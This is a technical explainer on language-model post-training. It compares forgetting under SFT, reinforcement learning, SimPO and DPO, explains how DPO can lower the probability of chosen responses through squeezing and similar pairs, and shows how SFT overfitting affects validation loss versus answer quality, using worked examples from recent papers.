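Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers, and it usually also lowers the probability of wrong ones. SFT does neither. DPO always lowers the probability of a rejected answer, but its pairs may come from anywhere. To find out which of these differences protects a model, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

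| Source of the answers | Only raises right answers | Also lowers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed set from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers, discards the wrong ones, takes what is in effect an SFT step on the rest, and then samples again from the updated model. The researchers trained each method under many settings and compared the runs with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities.

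The two methods in the top row forgot little. SimPO and SFT forgot considerably more at the same accuracy on the chemistry questions, and both moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. The source of the answers had a large effect, while lowering the probability of wrong answers had little effect in either row.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) learns from the same kind of pairs as DPO, but it compares the two answers directly instead of comparing each with a reference model. In this experiment the loss was:

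SimPO loss = −log σ(log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) − 1)

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. The standard version also divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, which this formula leaves out. The chosen answers were the same ones used for SFT, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked for correctness. Both methods therefore raised the probability of the same text, and SimPO differed mainly in comparing each chosen answer with a rejected one.

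This is the most direct published evidence against the idea that preference losses protect a model's existing knowledge. SimPO caused at least as much forgetting as SFT, which suggests that the contrast between two answers is not enough to protect that knowledge.

### How far does the result carry over to DPO?

SimPO has no reference model, but the formula above is exactly the DPO loss with β = 1 and a hypothetical reference model that gives every chosen answer a log-probability 1 nat higher than the rejected one's. The reference affects only how much weight each pair gets, so SimPO and DPO push the model in the same direction on any single pair.

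The weights can still differ greatly. If the starting model favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, SimPO's weight on that pair starts at almost 1 and stays above one half until the chosen answer leads by 1 nat, a change of 11 nats. DPO's weight at β = 0.1 starts at one half and falls to a quarter over the same change. If the starting model instead favours the chosen answer by 10 nats, SimPO's weight starts at about 0.0001, while DPO's again starts at one half. SimPO therefore concentrates on the pairs where the starting model most strongly favours the rejected answer. That could make it more disruptive than DPO, and the experiment can't rule this out because it did not include DPO.

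The rejected answers are a more serious limitation. They were wrong answers from an external model, which Shenfeld and colleagues do not name. If Qwen would never have written such answers, lowering their probability did little to correct its own mistakes. The chosen and rejected answers may also have differed in style, in which case Qwen could reduce the loss partly by learning to write like GPT-4o. It would have much less opportunity to do this if DPO compared two of its own answers.

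### Fresh samples and stale ones

*Retaining by Doing* also traces low forgetting to training on the model's own samples, and offers an explanation. In experiments, reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, although their objectives suggest it should forget more. SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), where π is the model being trained and π* is the ideal model. This penalises the model for missing anything the ideal model would produce. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which lets the model concentrate on one part of the ideal distribution and abandon the rest.

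The paper resolves this with bell curves. In its one-mode example, the model is a single curve over the old knowledge, and it can learn the new task, which lies some distance away, only by moving or stretching towards it. SFT did forget less in this example. When each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task (where 1 would be complete overlap), the SFT objective had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and the reinforcement learning objective had lost 0.70.

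In the example with several modes, the model has two curves, one over the old knowledge and another somewhat nearer the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first almost untouched. SFT first stretched the second curve and then drew probability away from the first, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. The paper argues that a real language model is more like this example, since it can already do many different things. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new task further away.

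Protection is easier in this example than in a real network because the two curves have separate positions and widths. A language model uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so a method may not be able to change its behaviour on one without affecting the other.

The paper's experiments on real models are more informative, especially those that vary how fresh the samples are. Its Self-SFT method samples five answers per question from the starting model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them for two passes. According to a theorem from Shenfeld and colleagues, sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct. The answers Self-SFT trains on should therefore be the language-model equivalent of the specially chosen labels that worked well in the digit network.

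Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own answers, caused severe forgetting. After a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained this way on MMLU questions, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.3 for GRPO. Self-SFT also moved the model much further from its starting point, with a divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. One likely reason is that five samples represent a whole distribution poorly. Repeated training on them raises the probability of those particular wordings far above its original level, and the learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models would have made this worse.

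Iterative-SFT prevented most of the forgetting by sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass. With two Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on instruction-following and MMLU questions was similar to or better than ordinary SFT's, with mild forgetting or none. So forgetting could be reduced without changing the loss or sampling new answers at every step, as long as the answers were updated as the model changed.

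Training on another model's answers does not always cause forgetting. In one of these SFT comparisons, Joshi and colleagues eliminated the forgetting by using a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Unfamiliar or stale answers may mostly make a model more prone to forgetting when the learning rate and batch size are high.

KL divergence is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting. The correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks whose divergences are on different scales. GRPO on an arithmetic game produced a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 3.0 and 14 points of forgetting. But divergence can also rank methods wrongly within a single task. In the Llama example above, Self-SFT had a lower divergence than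 ordinary SFT (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more.

### A rival explanation: which questions produce updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference to the questions a model learns from. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven tasks in a row. With SFT, accuracy on ScienceQA, one of the seven tasks, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence, and the score on MMMU, a general test, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With reinforcement learning, the MMMU score rose to 54.2%.

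GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward, so none is better than average and the question contributes nothing to the update. SFT still trains on such questions, often with a large gradient, because the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Lai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning protects old knowledge by concentrating on what the model can nearly do already. Like *Retaining by Doing*, they found that the KL penalty was not the main cause of this protection.

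Two replies dispute that GRPO's scoring is why it forgets little. *Retaining by Doing* tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward without comparing it to a group average. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, its scores on other tasks did not fall with REINFORCE or GRPO, but fell by 38.5 points with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that negative examples can't be the reason GRPO forgets little, because 1–0 Reinforce has none and forgets just as little.

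These replies do not refute the explanation in Lai and colleagues' June 2026 revision. REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce also make no update on a question the model always answers wrongly, so they are selective in the same way. Self-SFT is a better counterexample because it also excludes every question for which the starting model produced no correct answer, yet it still caused severe forgetting. Selecting manageable questions is therefore not enough to prevent severe forgetting.

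Lai and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for SFT (10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶), which may account for some of the difference in their results.

If selection helps, an ordinary DPO run doesn't automatically benefit, because every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether or not the model could have written the chosen answer. Selection happens only when a developer builds pairs from the model's own attempts, since a question with no correct attempt then yields no useful pair.

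### When the teacher resembles the student

Much SFT data now comes from a stronger "teacher" model, and research suggests that the forgetting depends partly on how well teacher and student match. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 40,000 maths solutions, written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside maths. Qwen3-14B-Base also forgot a good deal but improved on some knowledge and planning tasks.

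Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps the model's original preferences among them. A teacher from the same family is more likely to demonstrate strategies that the student already uses. This is plausible, but Gemma had also already gone through instruction tuning and Qwen had not, so Gemma had more assistant-like behaviour to lose.

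Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, report a similar mismatch. Their training method combines expert answers, teacher answers and the model's own samples. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method worked better without the answers from a Qwen teacher, which they attribute to Qwen's different style of reasoning. But when they trained the same Llama model with plain SFT, adding the Qwen answers raised its scores on all six maths benchmarks. The training was also in maths, so the results are weak evidence about the model's other knowledge.

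Other work changes the data more directly. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that SFT on data adapted to the model's own distribution caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also keeps the SFT loss, and uses sampling to bring outside answers closer to what the model would write. But even a perfect match between the data and the model at the start of training may not be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained with SFT on the starting model's successful coding answers learned less and forgot more than one trained with a method that kept sampling from the current student. This is consistent with the failure of Self-SFT.

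*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that forgetting comes from intensive training on text the model would not generate by itself, rather than from the SFT loss alone. This could reconcile the results above, since mild SFT can then be harmless, while aggressive SFT on a narrow dataset can damage even the task it is supposed to teach.

### Where preference pairs come from

The same question about data applies to DPO, because methods called "DPO" get their data in very different ways. In the standard case, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, another model or an older checkpoint wrote the preference pairs. As training proceeds, the model's own text may look less and less like them. Online DPO avoids this by making new pairs at every step. It samples several answers from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with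 the worst.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise that takes less compute, sampling one batch from the model before training starts and mixing it with existing pairs. Such data, which developers often call on-policy, is on-policy only at the start of training. In that respect it resembles Self-SFT more than reinforcement learning.

The source of the pairs changes what a model learns from DPO. When one model wrote both answers, they are likely to share its vocabulary, layout and length, so the effects of those features on unrelated text partly cancel, leaving something closer to the difference in quality. When a strong model wrote all the chosen answers and a weaker one wrote the rejected ones, every pair has the same difference in style, so it does not cancel. DPO then teaches a new style, as SFT would, along with the preference.

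We therefore learn little about the losses by comparing DPO on the model's own answers with SFT on answers from another source. *Towards On-Policy SFT* makes a fairer comparison, because its DPO and SimPO baselines also used the model's own samples, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for every method and β for DPO. SFT on the adapted data scored higher than both on every benchmark. Those scores combine the effects of learning and forgetting, but they are not evidence that a preference loss has a general advantage when SFT also has suitable data.

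### Why did DPO forget so little when SimPO forgot so much?

Thede and colleagues did not have the advantage of on-policy pairs. They used the same fixed preference data for seven models from three families, so the pairs can't have matched each model's own writing. By the reasoning of Shenfeld and colleagues, DPO should have forgotten about as much as SFT. It forgot roughly a fifth as much. These are the main differences between the experiments:

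| | SimPO (Shenfeld and colleagues) | DPO (Thede and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | The original model |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the main runs |
| Chosen answers | Identical to the SFT answers | From different sources |
| Basis of comparison | Equal accuracy on the new task | Learning rates chosen for comparable performance in the new domain |
| Models | One, with 3 billion parameters | Seven, with 4 to 80 billion |
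| Test of forgetting | Six benchmarks | 52 metrics, some of them for style |

Thede and colleagues suggest that the reference model makes DPO conservative. They may be right, but neither experiment tests this. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, GRPO forgot little even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a model can retain its abilities without one. The reference could still have helped DPO by giving less weight to pairs on which the model had already moved a long way, which matters most when training lasts long enough for that to happen.

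The difference in learning rates may explain some of SimPO's forgetting. SimPO's lowest rate was 50 times DPO's, and its highest was 450 times DPO's. A high rate can't be the whole reason, because models trained with reinforcement learning in the same study used rates of 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and forgot little. But a high rate may remove an advantage that an offline preference loss has at low rates, possibly because large steps disturb the partial cancellation between the effects of chosen and rejected answers on other text. Thede and colleagues' rerun with matched learning rates does not test this, since the shared rate was probably 10⁻⁶ or lower.

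The data seem at least as important as the loss. When SFT and SimPO both raised the probability of the same GPT-4o answers, the gap between them disappeared. Thede and colleagues never trained SFT on the chosen answers from their preference pairs. Their medical SFT data included flashcards and classification tasks, which call for brief replies, while the medical preference pairs held full answers to patients' questions. So it is not surprising that SFT shortened the models' replies much more than DPO did. They found the same ordering of the two methods with legal, medical and general data, which is evidence against a quirk of one dataset being the cause. But the SFT answers and the preference pairs came from separate collections each time, so the two methods were still trained on different kinds of data.

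Part of the conflict may come from how the two papers matched the models they compared, even if both sets of measurements are right. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had reached the same accuracy on questions with definite answers. To reach it, SimPO had to change what the model wrote, and it may have had to move the model about as far as SFT did. Thede and colleagues also aimed for comparable performance in the new domain, but they used one learning rate per method for all seven models, and the gains on individual tests often differed widely. Some DPO runs could therefore have widened many margins without changing the most probable answer, which would cause little forgetting. This can't explain the whole conflict, because DPO gained more than SFT on the legal tasks for five of the seven models and still forgot less on average.

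The difference in tests makes the conflict look somewhat larger than it is. Changes in length and formatting add to the drop that SFT causes in Thede and colleagues' average, but they barely affect scores on the six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues use.

Offline DPO most likely causes little forgetting when developers train lightly on pairs that require only modest changes, and it would probably lose much of this advantage if they trained as aggressively as with SFT. To test this, someone would have to train models with DPO on a set of pairs and with SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs, using learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ for both, and compare how much the models forget at equal accuracy on the new task.

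## When does DPO lower the probability of good answers?

DPO often makes the chosen responses less probable, even though it is meant to favour them. This happens mainly when the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly, or when the rejected response was already very improbable. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. This is often harmless, but in one experiment, DPO training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests cut its refusals by more than half.

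The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin. Suppose training changes a model's probabilities like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The log-ratios are ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for the chosen response and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the rejected one, so the margin is 1.61 nats. The loss has fallen and the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model is now half as likely to give the chosen response.

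Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drop in probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses also falls on held-out pairs, so the drop isn't limited to the training examples.

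### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland attribute much of the missing probability to the "squeezing effect", which occurs whenever training lowers the probability of an option that is already unlikely. Suppose the model is choosing the next token from four options, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower the probability of D.

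The step lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own current probability, so A's logit rises by 0.70, B's by 0.20 and C's by 0.09. After exponentiating, their weights grow by factors of about 2.01, 1.22 and 1.09. Because A is already so large, the total weight grows by a factor of 1.76. Dividing by that total leaves B and C with less probability than before, even though their logits went up.

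| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A instead | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

D had almost no probability to lose, so more than 90% of A's gain came from B and C, which the step did not target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that raising the largest logit is the most efficient way to increase the softmax denominator, which lowers D's probability.

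A step against A has no such side effect, and the other three options all gain. If the four options had started equal, a step against any one of them would have raised the other three equally. Squeezing is therefore worst when a few options hold most of the probability and the rejected one is very improbable. Both conditions are common in offline DPO, since pretrained models are usually confident about the next token and a rejected response from another writer often contains tokens the model would almost never choose.

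### Why the chosen response does not cancel the squeeze

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. In the earlier four-response example with free logits, the two pushes cancelled for the logits outside the pair, and the same happens here. If B is the chosen option and D the rejected one, a full step raises B's logit by 1, lowers D's by 1 and leaves A's and C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become about 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003. B's probability has doubled, and the ratio of A to C is the same as before.

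This works because both pushes act on the same distribution. In real text, as with the earlier pair about Paris and Lyon, they do so only up to and including the first token where the responses differ. Any words after "Lyon" in the rejected response are only pushed down, with nothing to offset the squeeze.

The squeeze can also affect the chosen response through the shared parameters. A step that makes the model more confident in its leading token after "Lyon" probably makes it somewhat more confident in its leading tokens elsewhere, and many tokens in a chosen response are not the leading ones. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect only for a simple classifier with a push in one direction, and they leave how the two pushes interact in a full language model to later work. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis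 and reproduces the effect, but only in a small artificial model.

### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including the chosen and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

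During DPO, the probability of the chosen response typically rose a little at first and then declined, and the other tracked responses also became less likely. Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability had moved to the model's most likely token at each position along the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight passes through the data. In SFT, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this growing confidence is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

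Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected response probable enough that lowering its probability resembles the step against A in the table. They tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two language models as judges. Before DPO, the model given the extra SFT produced slightly worse answers, winning about 47% of comparisons with the standard pipeline. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to one judge and 60% according to the other. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which were rarer with the remedy, so it may understate the benefit.

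A later test was less encouraging. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, the smallest of the models Ren and Sutherland had used. These are changes from the SFT model, in log units:

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
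| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

SFT on both responses reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not help the chosen ones. IPO, which targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, did much better, as did Cal-DPO, which ties the log-ratios to fixed targets. Gate-DPO, the paper's own method, scales down the rejected response's log-ratio once that response has become very improbable, which removes most of the push that causes squeezing. Its success is good evidence that this push caused most of the fall, at least in a small model trained for five or six passes.

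These numbers are less alarming than they look because they apply to whole responses. In a 100-token response, a fall of 11.9 nats lowers the probability of each token by about 11% on average. A response unrelated to the prompt should be improbable anyway, so a fall in its probability doesn't by itself mean the model has lost any knowledge.

### Pairs that are too similar

Squeezing can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-token responses. In that case the two responses share their whole context, so the pushes on the logits cancel as they should. The researchers first trained models to respond to a statement with agreement or disagreement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability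 of "Yes" rose sharply.

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It multiplies an internal state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by another list for each token, called the token's unembedding. Training can't set each logit freely, because a change in the internal state affects all the tokens at once. A toy version with one number per token shows what can go wrong. Let a negative value stand for disagreement, and let "Never" be the stronger form:

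| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

DPO moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = +1, the direction of agreement. The margin between them grows by 1 nat, as intended, but the move favours "No" over "Never" only because "No" is less negative. "Yes" is less negative still, so the move favours it even more. Real unembeddings have thousands of numbers and also change during training, which works in favour of "No", so DPO doesn't always have this effect.

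A large fall in the probability of a good answer can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but lower-case "yes" and versions with a space in front became more likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition for when a chosen response falls. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a pair:

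change in log π(chosen) ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the dot product is 5, the chosen response's log-probability falls by C and the rejected one's falls by 4C. The margin grows by 3C even though both responses become less probable. If the two squared norms were swapped, DPO would make both responses more probable, including the rejected one.

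In their experiments, the rejected response often had a larger gradient than the chosen one, and in that case both become less probable. One likely reason is that improbable tokens have larger gradients. The rejected response's gradient should then grow as DPO makes that response less probable, which would fit the pattern where the chosen response's probability rises at first and falls later.

It is less clear which kind of similarity between two responses makes the chosen one less probable. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had linked the fall to pairs that differ in only a few words. Razin and colleagues tested this by training three models on groups of 512 pairs, sorted by different measures of similarity. The number of differing words did not predict the fall. Their CHES score, which is based on the model's internal states, ranked the groups perfectly, and the chosen responses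 became more probable in the groups with the lowest scores. To calculate it, they add up the internal states over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, which may be why it works.

The similarity that should help DPO spare unrelated text can therefore also drag the chosen response down with the rejected one.

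### How training to refuse produced compliance

The clearest example of harm comes from a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained each with DPO to prefer refusals, using two of the model's own answers to each request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

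For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and probability moved from refusals in general to compliance. This resembles the "No" and "Never" case, but with full sentences. Training separately on pairs with two compliant answers had the same effect.

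These pairs came from the model's own output, so on-policy sampling does not fully prevent the problem. It keeps the rejected answer from being very improbable, which should limit squeezing, but it also tends to produce pairs of similar answers. The best remedy was to discard most of the data. Refusal rates rose when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more than that.

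### When a fall is expected and harmless

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen responses somewhat. If the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio, log π − log π_ref, equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. The standard pipeline comes close to this case when SFT used the same chosen responses.

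Calling the decline inevitable is too strong, since chosen responses are usually better than the average sample. In the earlier example where only A had a reward, the ideal result raised A's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, while the average log-probability of samples from the reference fell by 0.12 nats. But the argument is useful for interpreting measurements. When the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output, their average log-probability falls by roughly KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the training prompts, so displacement mostly measures how far the model has moved from the reference.

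Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) identify another reason in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) sums π_ref · t ln t over all responses, where t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. Although t ln t is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, the full sum is smallest when every t is 1, because lowering some probabilities means raising others. However, the paper proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data. Both responses in a pair can then drop to 37% of their reference probability without increasing the penalty. The ideal solution keeps them at or below that level as long as some response outside the data has a reward at least as high, which is nearly always the case.

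They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With their own loss, SquaredPO, which strengthens the restraint on a response as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%. But after one pass, the two models scored almost the same on standard chat benchmarks, so this much displacement did not visibly harm general answers.

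A fall in the chosen answer's probability is harmless when many answers are about equally good. Someone who asks for a summary or travel advice loses nothing if the model gives a different good answer. Won and colleagues interpret displacement as a smoothing of the distribution over many acceptable responses. They find that such smoothing goes with better general instruction-following, while knowledge questions benefit from updates that concentrate probability. Their account is hard to reconcile with squeezing, which raises the probability of tokens that were already the most likely. Both accounts could be right, for different datasets, but Ren and Sutherland measured the rise in those tokens directly in small models, and this favours squeezing as the explanation there.

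A fall in a chosen answer's probability matters more when few answers are correct, because most of the answers that could gain that probability are wrong. For this reason, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with several earlier findings that DPO tends to lower performance in maths and reasoning. A fall also matters when a developer uses a stronger model's answers as the chosen responses, because the weaker model is supposed to reproduce them.

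### Putting some SFT back into the loss

The most direct remedy adds a reward for keeping the chosen response probable:

loss = −log σ(β · m) − λ · log π(chosen | x)

The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a coefficient λ. In the numerical example above, ‖g⁺‖² was 4 and the dot product was 5. With β = 0.1 and the pair's starting weight of 0.5, DPO's initial push on the chosen response is 0.1 · 0.5 · (4 − 5) = −0.05. The added term contributes 4λ, so any λ above 0.0125 stops the response's probability from falling. Many implementations average this term over the tokens, so for a 100-token response λ would have to exceed 1.25. With λ = 0.2 averaged this way, the probability would keep falling until the pair's weight had dropped from 0.5 to 0.08.

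Pal and colleagues proposed a more limited version called DPO-Positive. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the loss is the same as DPO's unless the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model (the starting model), in which case it adds a penalty. The ordinary SFT term keeps pushing the model towards the chosen text throughout training, so DPO-Positive is the better fit for someone who wants to preserve the starting model.

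In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop, although filtering the pairs raised refusals more. The term also trains the model on the wording and style of the chosen responses, whether or not these are why people preferred them. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that making chosen responses more probable doesn't consistently improve performance, and that developers can over-optimise this kind of term too.

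Training can also make a model worse at some tasks even when the probability of the chosen responses holds steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial filings with an SFT term and eight random seeds. The chosen responses stayed about as probable as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less probable. The model's accuracy hardly changed at extracting details from filings, but it fell by 3.5 points at writing structured tool calls and by 30 points at sorting requests into five categories.

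The sorting task required only a label, while most of the preference data favoured long analytical answers over shorter, vaguer ones. The model had also practised sorting in the SFT stage just before, so its decline on the task is weak evidence about pretrained knowledge. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term or compare other loss functions, so it is unclear whether the decline came from suppressing the rejected responses or from learning the style of the chosen ones.

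### What remains of the claim that DPO is gentle

Displacement shows that in trained networks, unlike in the idealised example, DPO also changes the relative odds of other responses. In the most direct comparison with SFT, Ren and Sutherland ran one series with the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for SFT and for the DPO stage that followed. Most of the tracked responses lost probability much faster once DPO began, and faster still when the SFT stage had been longer. So when both take steps of similar size, DPO can disturb the model's distribution on the training prompts more than SFT does.

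That is compatible with the low forgetting that Thede and colleagues measured. They used a very low learning rate for a single pass, and their loss apparently included an SFT term. Many benchmarks also score only one answer per question. If the model's top answer was already right, squeezing makes it more probable and the score doesn't change, even if the model stops producing the alternatives. The damage would show up in less varied answers, or on hard problems where the correct solution was the model's second or third choice and repeated sampling used to find it.

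The refusal experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that DPO is generally gentle, because DPO reversed the behaviour it was training, on prompts from its own dataset. The loss and the margin both improved, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from them. Logging the chosen response's probability would have given a warning, but the developer would still have had to read the model's new outputs to tell a harmless change of wording from a change of meaning.

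## What happens when supervised fine-tuning overfits?

A model that overfits during SFT often gives better answers than before, even as its loss on held-out answers gets worse. Repeating good examples many times does much less harm than you would expect from that loss. In the experiments that found serious damage, the main cause was usually the content of the examples, and repetition mattered because it gave the model time to learn that content.

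A rise in validation loss, the loss on held-out answers, is a poor signal for when to stop SFT, although it is the usual signal in much of machine learning. Validation loss measures the probability the model gives to one reference answer, and many other answers may be just as good.

### Why the loss can rise while answers improve

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, give an example from a held-out text that contains the words "press coverage of Manchester City". They compared the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after heavy overfitting. These are the probabilities for the word after "Manchester":

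| | United | City | Anything else | Loss on "City" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42.3% | 21.0% | 36.7% | 1.56 nats |
| After | 92.8% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 3.91 nats |

The loss has more than doubled because the next word happens to be "City". But "Manchester United" is also a good phrase, and the overfitted model is much less likely to continue with something odd. Averaging over many texts doesn't necessarily remove the increase in loss. If "United" were the next word two-thirds of the time and "City" the other third, the average loss would still rise from 1.09 to 1.35 nats.

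A few confident mispredictions can dominate the average loss. A reference word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9 nats to the total, however good the model's preferred word is. Someone reading the output sees the words the model produces but not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

The rise in loss reflects overconfidence. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model's probabilities, and for a developer who plans to run DPO next, because DPO's squeezing effect is worst when a few tokens hold most of the probability.

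### Early evidence from InstructGPT and LIMA

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI encountered this problem when they built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they describe training GPT-3 for 16 epochs (full passes through the data) on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. The model overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further training improved both its reward-model scores, which can be misleading, and its ratings from people. They don't report how large the improvement was. They chose their final SFT model by reward-model score because of these results.

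Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 prompts, people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not track the quality of the answers, so they picked checkpoints by hand using 50 held-out prompts. They chose checkpoints between the fifth and tenth epochs. Training past the point of lowest loss was therefore useful, but the last checkpoint was not the best.

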